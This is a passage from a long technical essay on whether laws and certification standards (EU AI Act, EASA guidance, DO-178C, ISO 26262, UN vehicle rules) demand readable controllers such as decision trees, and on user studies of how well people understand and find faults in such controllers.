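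### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, comes closer to a binding explainability requirement for physical controllers than anything in Articles 13, 14 or 86 of the EU AI Act. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields that include energy supply and transport. Companies that provide such AI must prepare and carry out a plan to explain its results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training. But they have to explain these things only as far as is technically feasible, so the maker of an opaque network can argue that a full explanation is impossible. The law does not require companies to use a readable controller instead.

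The United States has no general federal law that requires explainable controllers, and NIST's principles are voluntary. Lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, even if they use a complicated model, but this rule does not cover machine controllers. American manufacturers still have a reason to document their controllers, because anyone injured in an accident can sue, and a court can order the manufacturer to hand over design documents, test results and code. A readable controller might help the manufacturer defend its design or help the injured person find a fault in it.

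### A robot, a power grid and an aircraft

Suppose three companies in the EU each install a learned controller in late 2028. The first controller moves a robot arm in a factory, the second switches lines and shifts loads in a power grid, and the third steers an aircraft away from other aircraft.

| | Factory robot | Power grid | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of duties | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, if the controller is a safety component | Aviation law |
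| Information for users | What the robot will do and why, where relevant, plus new rules based on Article 13 | Instructions and interpretable output under Article 13 | Aviation rules that take Article 13 into account |
| Human control | People can correct the robot at any time | People can override the controller and stop it safely | Aviation rules that take Article 14 into account |
| Right to an explanation under Article 86 | No | No | No |
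| Duty to use a readable controller | No | No | None in the AI Act |

How the law treats the robot depends largely on how its engineers divide the work. If a separate camera system stops the arm whenever someone enters the cell, that system is clearly a safety component, and the Commission gives almost the same example. The controller that moves the arm may then be exempt from the strictest rules, provided that its failure could not hurt anyone while the camera system works. Manufacturers therefore have a legal reason, as well as technical ones, to keep the safety function small and separate.

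The power grid is the hardest case to classify. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines define the high-risk category for infrastructure narrowly. In the Commission's examples, a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for a human operator to check is not.

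The recitals also make it unclear whether a grid controller counts as a safety component. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect it directly but are not necessary for it to function. By this description, a monitor that disconnects an overloaded line would be a safety component, but the controller that runs the whole grid might not be, even though its failure could do far more damage. The amended Article 6 supports counting the controller, since it includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. An article outweighs a recital, and the Commission already treats traffic-light control as high-risk, so the grid company would be wise to follow Articles 13 and 14.

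The aircraft is the simplest case under the AI Act, because the Act leaves almost everything to aviation law. The Act's Annex I entry for the EU's basic aviation law mentions only unmanned aircraft, but this makes little practical difference, because the Commission must also take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI safety components in aircraft with pilots. The manufacturer's detailed obligations will be in those rules and in EASA's guidance.

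## What aviation and vehicle approval demands

EASA's guidance on AI starts from how authorities already approve ordinary aircraft software. Engineers write most of that software to DO-178C, a 2011 standard that both EASA and the FAA accept as a means of compliance. DO-178C does not separately require explainability. It rests on the assumption that people wrote the program and can say what each part is for, which is not true of a learned controller.

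### From a requirement to a line of code

Under DO-178C, engineers work down from requirements to code. If the standard applied to the braking car, a high-level requirement might be that the gap never reaches 0. A low-level requirement might be that the car brakes whenever the gap is at most 1, which a programmer would turn into a line of code. Engineers record the links between requirements and code in both directions, so a reviewer can pick any line of code and find the requirement that justifies it. If a low-level requirement does not follow from a higher one, DO-178C calls it a derived requirement, and the people who assess the safety of the whole aircraft must review it.

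Engineers also write tests from the requirements and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there. The check is stricter where a failure would be more dangerous.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | Every condition, showing that it can change the outcome on its own |
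| B | Hazardous | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No minimum |

The rule for the braking car has three conditions. The car brakes if the gap is at most 1, or if the gap is at most 2 and the speed is high. Four tests are enough for level A: gap 1 at low speed, gap 2 at low speed, gap 2 at high speed, and gap 3 at high speed. Each test differs from the next in only one condition, and the action changes each time. The first and second tests differ in whether the gap is at most 1, the second and third in whether the speed is high, and the third and fourth in whether the gap is at most 2.

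Car makers use ISO 26262, whose sixth part covers software and is more explicit about readability than DO-178C. It lists simplicity, readability and comprehensibility among the properties that source code should have, and it recommends low complexity and rules such as avoiding recursion. Of all the standards in this area, it comes closest to demanding a readable controller. But it applies to source code, and a neural network's behaviour is determined by thousands of weights stored in a data file. The code that runs the network can therefore be short and readable even if nobody understands the controller.

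In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain where aviation's certification method fails for learned systems. All three work for companies with an interest in getting such systems approved (Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace). They point out that a learned system's behaviour comes from its training data, not from written requirements, and that nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement. Measuring test coverage also becomes pointless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and show almost nothing about what the network does with other inputs.

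### Would a decision tree restore the chain?

A decision tree would restore the lower part of the chain. Once the tree is exported as nested if-else statements, engineers can review each line, and test coverage is informative again. The braking car's tree has four leaves, so reaching them all takes at least four tests. The 11-node tree for the cruise controller needs at least six, and the 987-node version needs at least 494. If the tests miss a leaf, engineers can see which situation is untested.

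The upper part is harder, because each test in the tree also needs a reason. The first test in the 11-node tree is whether the car could still avoid a crash if the car ahead braked as hard as possible, which follows directly from the requirement not to crash. In the 987-node tree, hundreds of thresholds approximate a curve, and the only reason for each is that it reproduces the table. Engineers would have to treat most of these tests as derived requirements and justify each one.

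They could avoid this by treating the whole table as the low-level requirement. A short program can check that the tree matches every row, and the proof from controller synthesis connects the table to the high-level requirement. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets manufacturers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. This route looks promising, but it doesn't depend on readability, so it would work just as well for a tree with 85,685 tests or for a binary decision diagram.

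DO-178C requires manufacturers to qualify a tool, which means collecting evidence that it works correctly, if they rely on its output without checking it. Similarly, EASA may not require qualification of an AI-based tool if its output is fully and independently verified. A manufacturer would therefore probably have to qualify only the much simpler program that compares dtControl's tree with the table, not dtControl itself. The synthesis tool's output also needs an independent check, for example by a separate program that checks its proof.

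A tree learned by reinforcement has neither a table to match nor a proof. Engineers could still write a requirement for each leaf afterwards, such as "brake at gap 2 and high speed, because holding could close the gap". This is easy for a tree with eight leaves, and it might expose a leaf that nobody can justify. But people can write a requirement to fit almost any behaviour, so the exercise is useful only if the reviewer asks whether each requirement would have made sense before anyone had seen the tree.

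### EASA's levels of AI

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA sorts learned systems by how much authority they have and adds new kinds of evidence, rather than expecting the systems to restore this chain.

| Level | Who decides and acts | What the operator needs explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | A person, with better information from the system | Nothing beyond what existing design rules require |
| 1B | A person, with suggestions from the system | Enough to judge a suggestion |
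| 2A | The system does agreed tasks, and a person oversees it and can override it | Enough to cooperate with it |
| 2B | The system and a person work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks | Enough to discuss and adjust the plan |
| 3A | The system, with a person who can step in remotely | Enough to know when to override it |
| 3B | The system alone | Nothing, because there is no operator |

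EASA's 2026 summary adds a Level 0 for systems that process information in the background and have no link to a decision. A system that suggests the best airport for a diversion is Level 1B. A car that brakes by itself while a driver supervises it would be Level 2A.

Operators need more explanation as the system gains authority, until it no longer has an operator, but EASA expects engineers, authorities and investigators to need explanations at every level. If any system needs a readable controller, it is therefore probably one at Level 3B, where no one on board can correct a mistake and all checking must happen before or after the flight.

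EASA rates danger separately, using the same levels A to D as for conventional software. In 2024 it said it would at first accept supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples, only at level C or below, and unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, only at level D. A controller whose failure could destroy an aircraft is at level A, so these limits exclude it even if it is a decision tree with only three tests.

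### Learning assurance

EASA replaces tracing each line of code with learning assurance. This means all the planned work that gives sufficient confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the result meets its requirements and can handle new situations. The evidence mainly concerns data, training and testing.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V and calls the result a W. In the first V, developers collect data, train a model and test it. In the second, they install the model on the aircraft's computer and test it again, because a network can behave differently there. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA wants developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the data cover them, keep the training and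 test data apart, and document how they produced each version of the model. Developers must also show that any conversion of the trained model for the aircraft does not make it worse.

The most difficult objective, LM-04, is to put a number on how well the model generalises. One standard way to do this is Hoeffding's inequality. If a model is wrong in a share *e* of *n* independent test cases, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

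e + √(ln 20 / (2n)).

With 20,000 test cases and an error rate of 1%, the bound is about 0.01 + 0.0087, or 1.9%. That may be low enough for a system that suggests altitudes, but it is far too high for one that must prevent collisions. This makes EASA's limits on dangerous uses easier to understand.

A tree that exactly reproduces a finite table does not need such a bound for the states in the table, because a program can check them all. A tree that only imitates a neural network, even with only seven tests, has to generalise to new states as the network does, so developers need the same evidence about it.

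### What EASA wants explained

The concept paper calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess" and sets 19 objectives for it. The first nine concern developers, authorities, maintenance staff and investigators, and the other ten concern operators. The following table summarises the objectives and compares them with what a small tree controlling the braking car would provide.

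| Objectives | What the manufacturer should do | What the tree contributes |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 and 02 | List everyone except the operators who needs explanations, and what they need them for | Nothing |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that explain the model or its individual outputs | The tree explains both |
| EXP-04 and 07 | Have the system indicate how confident it is in its outputs, and monitor this | Nothing |
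| EXP-05 and 06 | Monitor whether inputs and performance stay within the specified limits | Nothing |
| EXP-08 and 09 | Record what people need to explain the system's behaviour afterwards | Investigators can follow each recorded decision by hand |
| EXP-10 to 13 | Work out which outputs need explaining, and make the explanations clear, relevant and suitably detailed | The tests on the path to a leaf are a good starting point |
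| EXP-14 to 16 | Provide explanations at the right time, and more detail on request | The path is available immediately, but someone has to design the display |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that the explanations are valid | The path is the actual reason for the action |
| EXP-18 and 19 | Train operators to deal with warnings from the monitors, and tell them about unsafe conditions in time | Nothing |

The tree largely meets EXP-03 and EXP-17 and helps with several others. Its clearest advantage over a neural network is on EXP-17. A manufacturer who adds explanations to a network must show that they are valid, and the experiments with saliency maps and SHAP suggest that this is difficult.

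The monitoring objectives are at least as important, and the tree does not help meet them. A manufacturer has to add a separate monitor, which would work equally well with a neural network.

EASA's example methods for EXP-03 are all for neural networks that process images. They include saliency maps, pictures that make a particular neuron respond strongly, and simple approximations of the network around one input. EASA presents these only as illustrations, and Bezzecchi and colleagues write that manufacturers may also choose more interpretable architectures or extract rules from a network. ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a general specification on explainability, also lists inherently interpretable models alongside post-hoc methods, so a readable controller is one option among several.

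EASA also accepts that manufacturers may not always be able to open the black box enough to meet all the objectives, in which case they must reduce the remaining risk in some other way. This leaves room for opaque controllers, though EASA does not say in the concept paper that manufacturers can skip the explanations.

EASA is mostly concerned with whether an explanation is useful to operators. It should help them judge whether a decision is appropriate, and it might include the system's goal, the facts it considered and the trade-offs it made. In an emergency, the explanation should be short or come later. EASA also counts pilots' training as explanation, since it helps them work out for themselves why the system did something. A manufacturer could therefore teach pilots a small decision tree before they fly.

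Investigators need a record that lets them reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident and find any unexpected behaviour. On an aircraft, this record has to survive a crash. EASA does not list the network's internal calculations among the data to record, but investigators can rerun the controller on the recorded inputs. If the controller is a decision tree, they don't have to do extra work to find out why it chose an action.

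### From guidance to binding rules

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, its first regulatory proposal on AI. According to EASA, the proposal contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning because EASA based the work on the 2024 concept paper, which had left it for later, according to the project's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*.

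The proposal treats explainability mainly as something operators need. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) quotes the aim of making systems "technically reliable and operationally understandable". In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA adds that operators need explanations to understand a system's limits and intervene safely. The proposal also keeps a limit on how dangerous a system's failure may be, and does not allow systems to keep learning in operation. Developers can train a new version on the ground but must introduce it through a controlled, documented process. Readable controllers suit this process because engineers can compare the old tree with the new one.

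The rules are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that, as of September, EASA had not yet published its responses. EASA had also not yet issued a second proposal, planned for 2026, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Manufacturers need that proposal to know exactly what they have to do.

### Reinforcement learning and symbolic AI

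EASA's proposed third issue of the concept paper, from June 2026, goes further than the rules by extending the paper's scope to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. Symbolic AI draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules, as older expert systems did.

mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes how EASA fits these techniques into one framework. Since nobody can trace a learned decision to a requirement, EASA uses the declared operating conditions as a "proxy". The manufacturer cannot say which rule produced an output, but can show that the system produced it under conditions for which there is evidence. The manufacturer also has to show that the material behind the system is correct, complete and representative. For machine learning, this material is the data or scenarios used in training, and for symbolic AI it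 is the knowledge base.

A controller trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of labelled examples, so the evidence has to concern the scenarios, and presumably also the simulator and the rewards. A readable tree might help an engineer notice a situation missing from the simulator, but the engineer would still have to add it to the simulator.

EASA wants separate assurance for symbolic AI, even though people can read its facts and rules. In a conventional program, people wrote every rule and can trace it, whereas a symbolic system combines its rules into conclusions that nobody wrote down. A knowledge base with 5,000 readable rules can therefore still produce a surprising answer. According to mefby, the framework has no easier route for readable models.

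Under the draft, EASA may lower the required assurance level by one step if a manufacturer demonstrates that an AI system makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. A collision-avoidance system seems a natural candidate, since it exists only to prevent accidents. The manufacturer would have to demonstrate the benefit through the system's performance, and a readable controller would not count as a benefit in itself.

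It is less clear where a synthesised controller belongs. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* classifies search and optimisation methods as symbolic AI, which could cover the algorithms that compute such controllers. But the tables these algorithms produce do not search for anything during flight. The authorities accepted ACAS X, whose tables came from an optimisation algorithm, before any of this guidance applied.

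### The industry standard

Manufacturers also need a machine-learning counterpart to DO-178C, the standard for conventional software. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), the committee's presentation to the FAA, describes conventional designs as made by "humans for humans", so people can explain and audit them. The design of a machine-learning model, however, is not directly understandable.

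Like EASA, the committee asks for more evidence about the learning process. The first issue of the standard covers only supervised learning done before the system goes into service, and only up to level C, which for air traffic management software is one level higher than EASA's 2024 limit. It doesn't cover human factors, so a manufacturer could follow the whole standard and still have to work out what to explain to pilots.

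The standard is also late. A first ballot in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments, after which the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. A separate report on human factors is due the same day. A report on what the standard would need for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027, so manufacturers will have no agreed standard for such controllers for some time.

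Distillation might offer a way around this. Training a tree or a small network to imitate a controller that was trained by reinforcement learning is supervised learning, with the original controller's actions as the labels. But the standard also requires good data, and the labels are only as good as the controller that produced them. An authority would have good reason to ask how the manufacturer knows the labels are right. The manufacturer could answer much more easily if they came from a table with a proof.

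### The FAA's position

The FAA has not written general rules for machine learning. It prefers to learn from individual projects, and its 2024 roadmap for AI safety recommends starting with uses in which a failure would do little harm. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the roadmap as requiring manufacturers to show that decisions are traceable to requirements, and that people can understand or oversee them. By that summary, a system could meet the second requirement if a pilot can oversee it without understanding how it works.

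The FAA's roadmap separates "learned" AI, which no longer changes, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that learning AI could become less safe over time. The FAA also holds designers and developers responsible for a system's behaviour, whatever it has learned. It therefore wants to start with fixed models, which include all exact trees and tables.

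An FAA research plan on air traffic systems concludes that existing practices do not address explainability, and that the established method of tracing requirements down to the lowest level is not appropriate or feasible for many AI technologies. The FAA is therefore unlikely to require a readable controller just to preserve that method.

The best evidence of what the FAA accepts comes from a Collins Aerospace system that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Its small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Because the pilot makes the decision, a failure would have only minor effects, so the system is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and procedure, and the test results. The two then agreed on how to show compliance, and the FAA recorded the method in an approved document. According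 to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the network got no special relief from the usual requirements.

This shows that the FAA can accept a neural network without anyone turning it into a readable form. But the system was a favourable case because the original algorithm can calculate the right answer for any input, so developers can check the network against it as often as they like. Most controllers trained by reinforcement learning have no such reference.

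The FAA has some doubts about ED-324 because the standard focuses on how developers build a model rather than on the finished product. The agency has told manufacturers to set requirements for six properties of the trained model and show that the model meets them: precision, behaviour inside and outside the intended conditions, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small changes in the input, and completeness of the data. Readability is not on the list, though a readable controller would make some of this work easier. For example, an engineer can find where a small change in the gap alters the braking car's action by reading the thresholds in the tree, but would have to search for these points in a network.

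A US government report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), examines run-time assurance, in which monitors and backups protect the system during flight. It also recommends new AI-specific standards and says safety-critical uses will require significant progress in certification.

### Pilots who reject black boxes

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, is stricter than either authority. In Halldale's article, it calls "black box" systems unsuitable for use on board aircraft, in safety systems, in air traffic control and in maintenance. It uses the term for systems whose inputs, processing and decisions people cannot understand or track. It wants AI to meet the same standards as every other part of an aircraft, and to be understood no less well just because it is labelled "AI".

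Pilots have good reasons to insist on this, but the association's position does not specify how much people must understand. People can follow how ACAS X looks up an advisory, but nobody can understand its millions of table entries as a whole. If following the lookup is enough, a neural network with a complete record of its inputs and calculations might also qualify, but if people must understand the whole rule, ACAS X would fail. The association also wants pilots to make all the decisions, so a controller that flew the aircraft by itself would not meet its demands even if it were readable.

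### Road vehicles

Car makers also have one set of standards for ordinary code and newer, separate guidance for AI. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and is used alongside ISO 26262. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It mainly requires an assurance argument, which is a structured explanation of why the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim.

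For the braking car, the main claim might be that the car does not hit the vehicle ahead. Supporting claims could be that the camera estimates the gap accurately enough, that the controller brakes in time if the estimate is right, and that a monitor detects when the camera is blinded. A small decision tree would be excellent evidence for the claim about the controller, as would a formal proof about a neural network, but the tree would be no evidence for the claims about the camera and the monitor. Explainability can strengthen the argument, but the specification does not require a readable model.

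SAE International's technical report *Artificial Intelligence in Ground Vehicles* (2026) leaves out some techniques that do not necessarily learn from data, such as search algorithms. The same synthesis program could therefore produce a car controller that falls outside the report's scope and an aircraft controller that falls within EASA's definition.

Many countries outside the United States approve vehicles under UN regulations. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways without constant supervision by the driver. Manufacturers must give the approval authority a simple explanation of the system's functions and control strategies. The explanation required is at the level of "the car keeps a distance that depends on its speed". An engineer can write such a description for a system that contains neural networks, but must support it with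 analysis and tests.

The regulation also requires a recorder that stores, among other events, when the driver switched the system on or off, when the system prompted the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These data can show whether the driver or the car was in control at the time of a crash, which is important for liability, but not why the car braked. EASA's guidance goes further and calls for enough data to reconstruct the system's inputs and outputs.

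UN negotiators have drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft requires a safety case much like the assurance argument in ISO/PAS 8800, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and incident reports once the vehicles are on the road. Assessors must be able to understand the safety case, but this requirement applies to the argument, so a manufacturer can meet it even if nobody can read the controller itself.

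### What a readable controller is worth to a manufacturer

The table below compares the main demands. "Readable" means a small tree that actually controls the system, and "opaque" means a neural network.

| Demand | Readable controller | Opaque controller |
|---|---|---|
| Readable source code, as in ISO 26262 | Meets it | The program can meet it, but the weights are still unreadable |
| Tracing code to requirements, as in DO-178C | Meets it if each test has a reason, or if the tree matches a proven table | Does not meet it, so learning assurance takes its place |
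| Valid explanations for operators | Has the right reasons, but someone must present them well | Needs evidence that the explanations are true |
| Representative data and realistic scenarios | Does not help much | Can meet it with the same evidence |
| Monitoring of operating conditions | Needs a separate monitor | Needs a separate monitor |
| Records for investigators | Needs a recorder, but the record is easier to interpret | Needs a recorder |
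| Safety case | Supports the claims about decisions | Can support the same claims with proof and tests |
| EASA's limit on dangerous uses | Gets no exemption for being readable | Must stay within it |

No authority requires a readable controller for its own sake, and a manufacturer that uses one still has to do most of the other approval work. Readability saves the most work when the controller itself is the difficult part to approve. If the main risk is that a camera misjudges the distance ahead, a readable braking rule will hardly shorten the approval process.

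The manufacturer may benefit more if it can persuade the authority that the controller is not an AI system. Suppose a synthesis tool computes a table with a proof, a learning program turns the table into a tree, and an independent checker confirms that the two agree everywhere. The aircraft then runs ordinary if-else statements that engineers can trace, and machine learning was only a tool whose output the checker verified. On this view, the tree would come under DO-178C alone, and EASA's limit on dangerous uses would not apply.

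This argument is fairly strong for a synthesised controller, because its safety does not depend on how well any component was trained. It is much weaker for a tree that imitates a neural network, because the tree's behaviour still comes from training data, even if the tree is easy to read. EASA's published definitions do not settle either case, so a manufacturer should raise the question with the authority before choosing a design.

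## What people understand and find when they read a controller

A readable controller saves approval work only if its reviewers understand it and notice when something is wrong. These are different abilities, since a certifier may correctly work out that a car holds its speed at gap 2 and high speed without realising that it could crash there. Most experiments have tested understanding. People do fairly well in them when asked to work out one action, but badly when asked to judge everything a rule allows.

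### Working out a single action

Andrew Silva and colleagues ran a small study for *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Participants answered five prompts with each of three aids, which were a decision tree, a decision list (if-then rules in a fixed order) and a simple neural network. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as more usable. The network is easy to outperform on these measures, since working through even a small one by hand takes a lot of arithmetic.

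*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a larger experiment comparing trees with written explanations and programs. The 231 online participants predicted an agent's decisions more accurately with a tree than with either of two kinds of text, and found programs harder to use than trees or text. People with more computer science experience favoured trees and programs more, so an engineer may benefit more from a tree than a lawyer does.

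Some non-experts struggle with even the smallest trees. *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for end users, showed interviewees a tree with two features and two levels. One participant called decision trees "the most logical one", but another thought a tree would be harder to explain to family members because it is not natural language. Participants also wanted to see their own case marked on the tree, which a controller's display could easily do by highlighting the path for the current state.

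Researchers usually measure a tree by its number of nodes, but the length of the path a reader has to follow may matter more. When 69 people answered 98 questions about classification trees, the most important factor was the depth of the leaf that a question concerned, ahead of the number of leaves and the number of branches at each test. The two trees for the braking car each have three tests, but their paths differ in length. If the first test is "gap at most 2", four of the eight states need one test, two need two and two need three, an average of 1.75. If the first test is speed, every state needs two. A program that minimises the number of nodes would treat these trees as equally good. Total size still matters for general questions, which involve many paths.

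Recent work has added little evidence from user studies. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) avoids their cost by measuring how much time and memory a computer needs to run a controller. Running time is a doubtful substitute for human understanding, because even a very large tree can run quickly. A balanced tree with 85,685 tests needs at most 17 of them for any one decision. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* measures interpretability by the number of leaves and acknowledges that controlled user studies are still needed.

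*ReShap* (2026) included an experiment in which fifty participants saw situations from the video game Ms. Pac-Man, together with a decision tree, and had to infer the tree's action. The experiment measured accuracy and response time, and participants rated their trust after four trials. This design can show whether people can follow one particular tree. It did not compare the tree with another representation, and participants did not have to find faults.

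### Judging everything a rule allows

Engineers often write specifications in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Its operator G means that a condition holds at every step in a period, and F means that it holds at one step or more. An invented specification for the braking car might be

G[0,20](gap ≥ 1) and F[0,30](gap ≥ 3).

The formula requires the gap to be at least 1 at every step from 0 to 20 and to reach 3 at some step from 0 to 30. If the engineer wants the car to avoid a collision for all 30 steps, this formula is not enough, because it permits a crash at step 25, even though it is easy to imagine a trip that satisfies it and ends well.

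*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people notice such gaps in signal temporal logic (STL) specifications. The 62 adult participants came mostly from the general public, but some came from research groups in formal methods, the field that uses logic to specify and check systems. After a tutorial and practice questions with feedback, each participant judged 30 specifications for a team playing capture the flag on a grid. For each specification, they decided whether every plan that met it would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet it.

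Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. The format did not significantly affect how accurately they judged the specifications, though they tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot be the whole problem. Length had no significant effect either, though the longest specification had only 49 symbols.

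Participants were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the team to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Wrongly accepting a specification is the worse mistake for a certifier, because it means approving a dangerous system.

The follow-up experiment, reported in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, was designed to make people look further. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) recruited 55 adults and divided most of them into three groups. One group only judged the specifications. The other two had to draw three winning routes before answering "valid", or one losing route before answering "invalid". A program told one of these two groups whether each route met the specification.

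The three groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, with no significant difference between them, although drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent. Many participants misread the specification even while working with it, and without feedback, 34% of the routes they drew violated it. When a specification was invalid, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn routes that met it than people who answered correctly. Presumably, they had found three winning routes and concluded that every route meeting the specification would win.

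| | First experiment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications per person | 30 | 10 |
| Length of a specification | 17 to 49 symbols | 43 to 97 symbols |
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 |
| Average accuracy | 45% | 65% |
| Share people knew, if they guessed the rest at random | 18% | 30% |

The last row roughly adjusts for the different number of answer choices. If people know a share *k* of the answers and guess the rest, their accuracy in the follow-up is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, which equals 65% when *k* is 30%. People don't guess at random, as their tendency to answer "valid" shows, but the improvement is clearly smaller than the raw scores suggest. Using several reviewers would not help much, since a majority of three who were each right 65% of the time and made independent mistakes would be right about 72% of the time.

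Siu told MIT News that formal methods might make systems interpretable in some restricted sense, but "not for anything close to practical system validation". This is a serious problem for the case for readable controllers. A program can check whether a controller meets its specification, so people are needed mainly to judge whether the specification permits something nobody wanted, and participants did very badly at this.

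However, these experiments did not test how people read controllers. A specification rules out some behaviour and leaves the rest open, whereas a controller with one action per state leaves much less open. The participants' task is closer to reading a permissive controller, where the reader has to consider every combination of allowed actions. The results give good reason to doubt that a formal representation is automatically understandable, but they do not show how well people read a ten-node decision tree for a car.

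Few researchers had tested such claims before. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic interpretable or used a similar term. None included an experiment in which people other than the authors interpreted the specifications.

### When transparency hides a mistake

People can understand a model and still overlook its errors. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model predicted each price as a weighted sum of either two or eight of the apartment's features, and both versions gave the same prediction for nearly all the apartments. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price.

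Participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. They were no more likely than others to follow its advice on ordinary apartments, although following it would have improved their estimates.

One of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its price included $1.05 million for the bathrooms alone. Participants who saw the model's weights could work this out, but surprisingly, they stayed closer to the inflated price than those who saw no weights. The result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with lower prices.

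The researchers suspected that the extra information distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In another experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and those who saw the weights then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers tried adding a note that pointed out unusual apartments, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

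A certifier with a week to study a decision tree is not in the same position as an online participant estimating prices, but the remedies would still be easy to adopt. Before reading the tree, the certifier could write down what the car should do in unusual situations, such as meeting a stationary car just after a bend, and then compare those answers with the tree's actions. Otherwise, the tree's orderly reasons may make its actions seem more sensible than they are.

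Explanations can also take up attention that people need for their work. In 2021, Rohan Paleja and colleagues studied people building with a robot in Minecraft. Information about the robot's decision-making helped novices but made experts perform worse. This matters more for operators than for certifiers, who do not have to act while they read.

### Faults that people found by reading

The best evidence that reading can reveal faults comes from individual cases. In the cruise-control example, Ashok and colleagues report that their 11-node tree was clear enough to reveal a bug in the original model of the two cars. The tests in this tree come from the equations of motion, so a reader can compare the controller with those equations. If a table forbids acceleration where it is safe according to the equations, the tree needs extra branches for the exceptions, and an engineer will want to know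 why. Ashok and colleagues also mention a manufacturing case in which their software helped people examine a controller, but they know of it only from a private communication.

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2015), in *Counterexample Explanation by Learning Small Strategies in Markov Decision Processes*, used trees to locate errors that a program had already detected. Their method looks for the sequence of choices most likely to make a system fail and turns them into a small tree. The tree describes how to make the system fail, which is often simpler than describing how to run it.

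One of their examples is a protocol that should prevent two users from accessing two resources at the same time. The program found that they could still do so with a probability of up to 20%. For a version with about 1.8 million states, the tree had 17 nodes. It showed that one user had to request the first resource and the other user the second for this to happen, which led the researchers to a particular command. When they read its code, they saw that it sometimes granted access when it should have refused. The forbidden state came only after a further step, so someone who looked only at the moment of failure could have blamed the wrong command.

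In another example, devices on a network choose their own addresses and must resolve any conflicts. A seven-node tree showed that a conflict can remain if a device detects it too late. The probability of this was at most 0.9%.

In the video game Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a Pong controller on quantities such as the distance between objects and distilled it into a decision tree. When they followed the tree's path for one situation, they saw that it compared the controller's paddle with the opponent's and largely ignored the ball.

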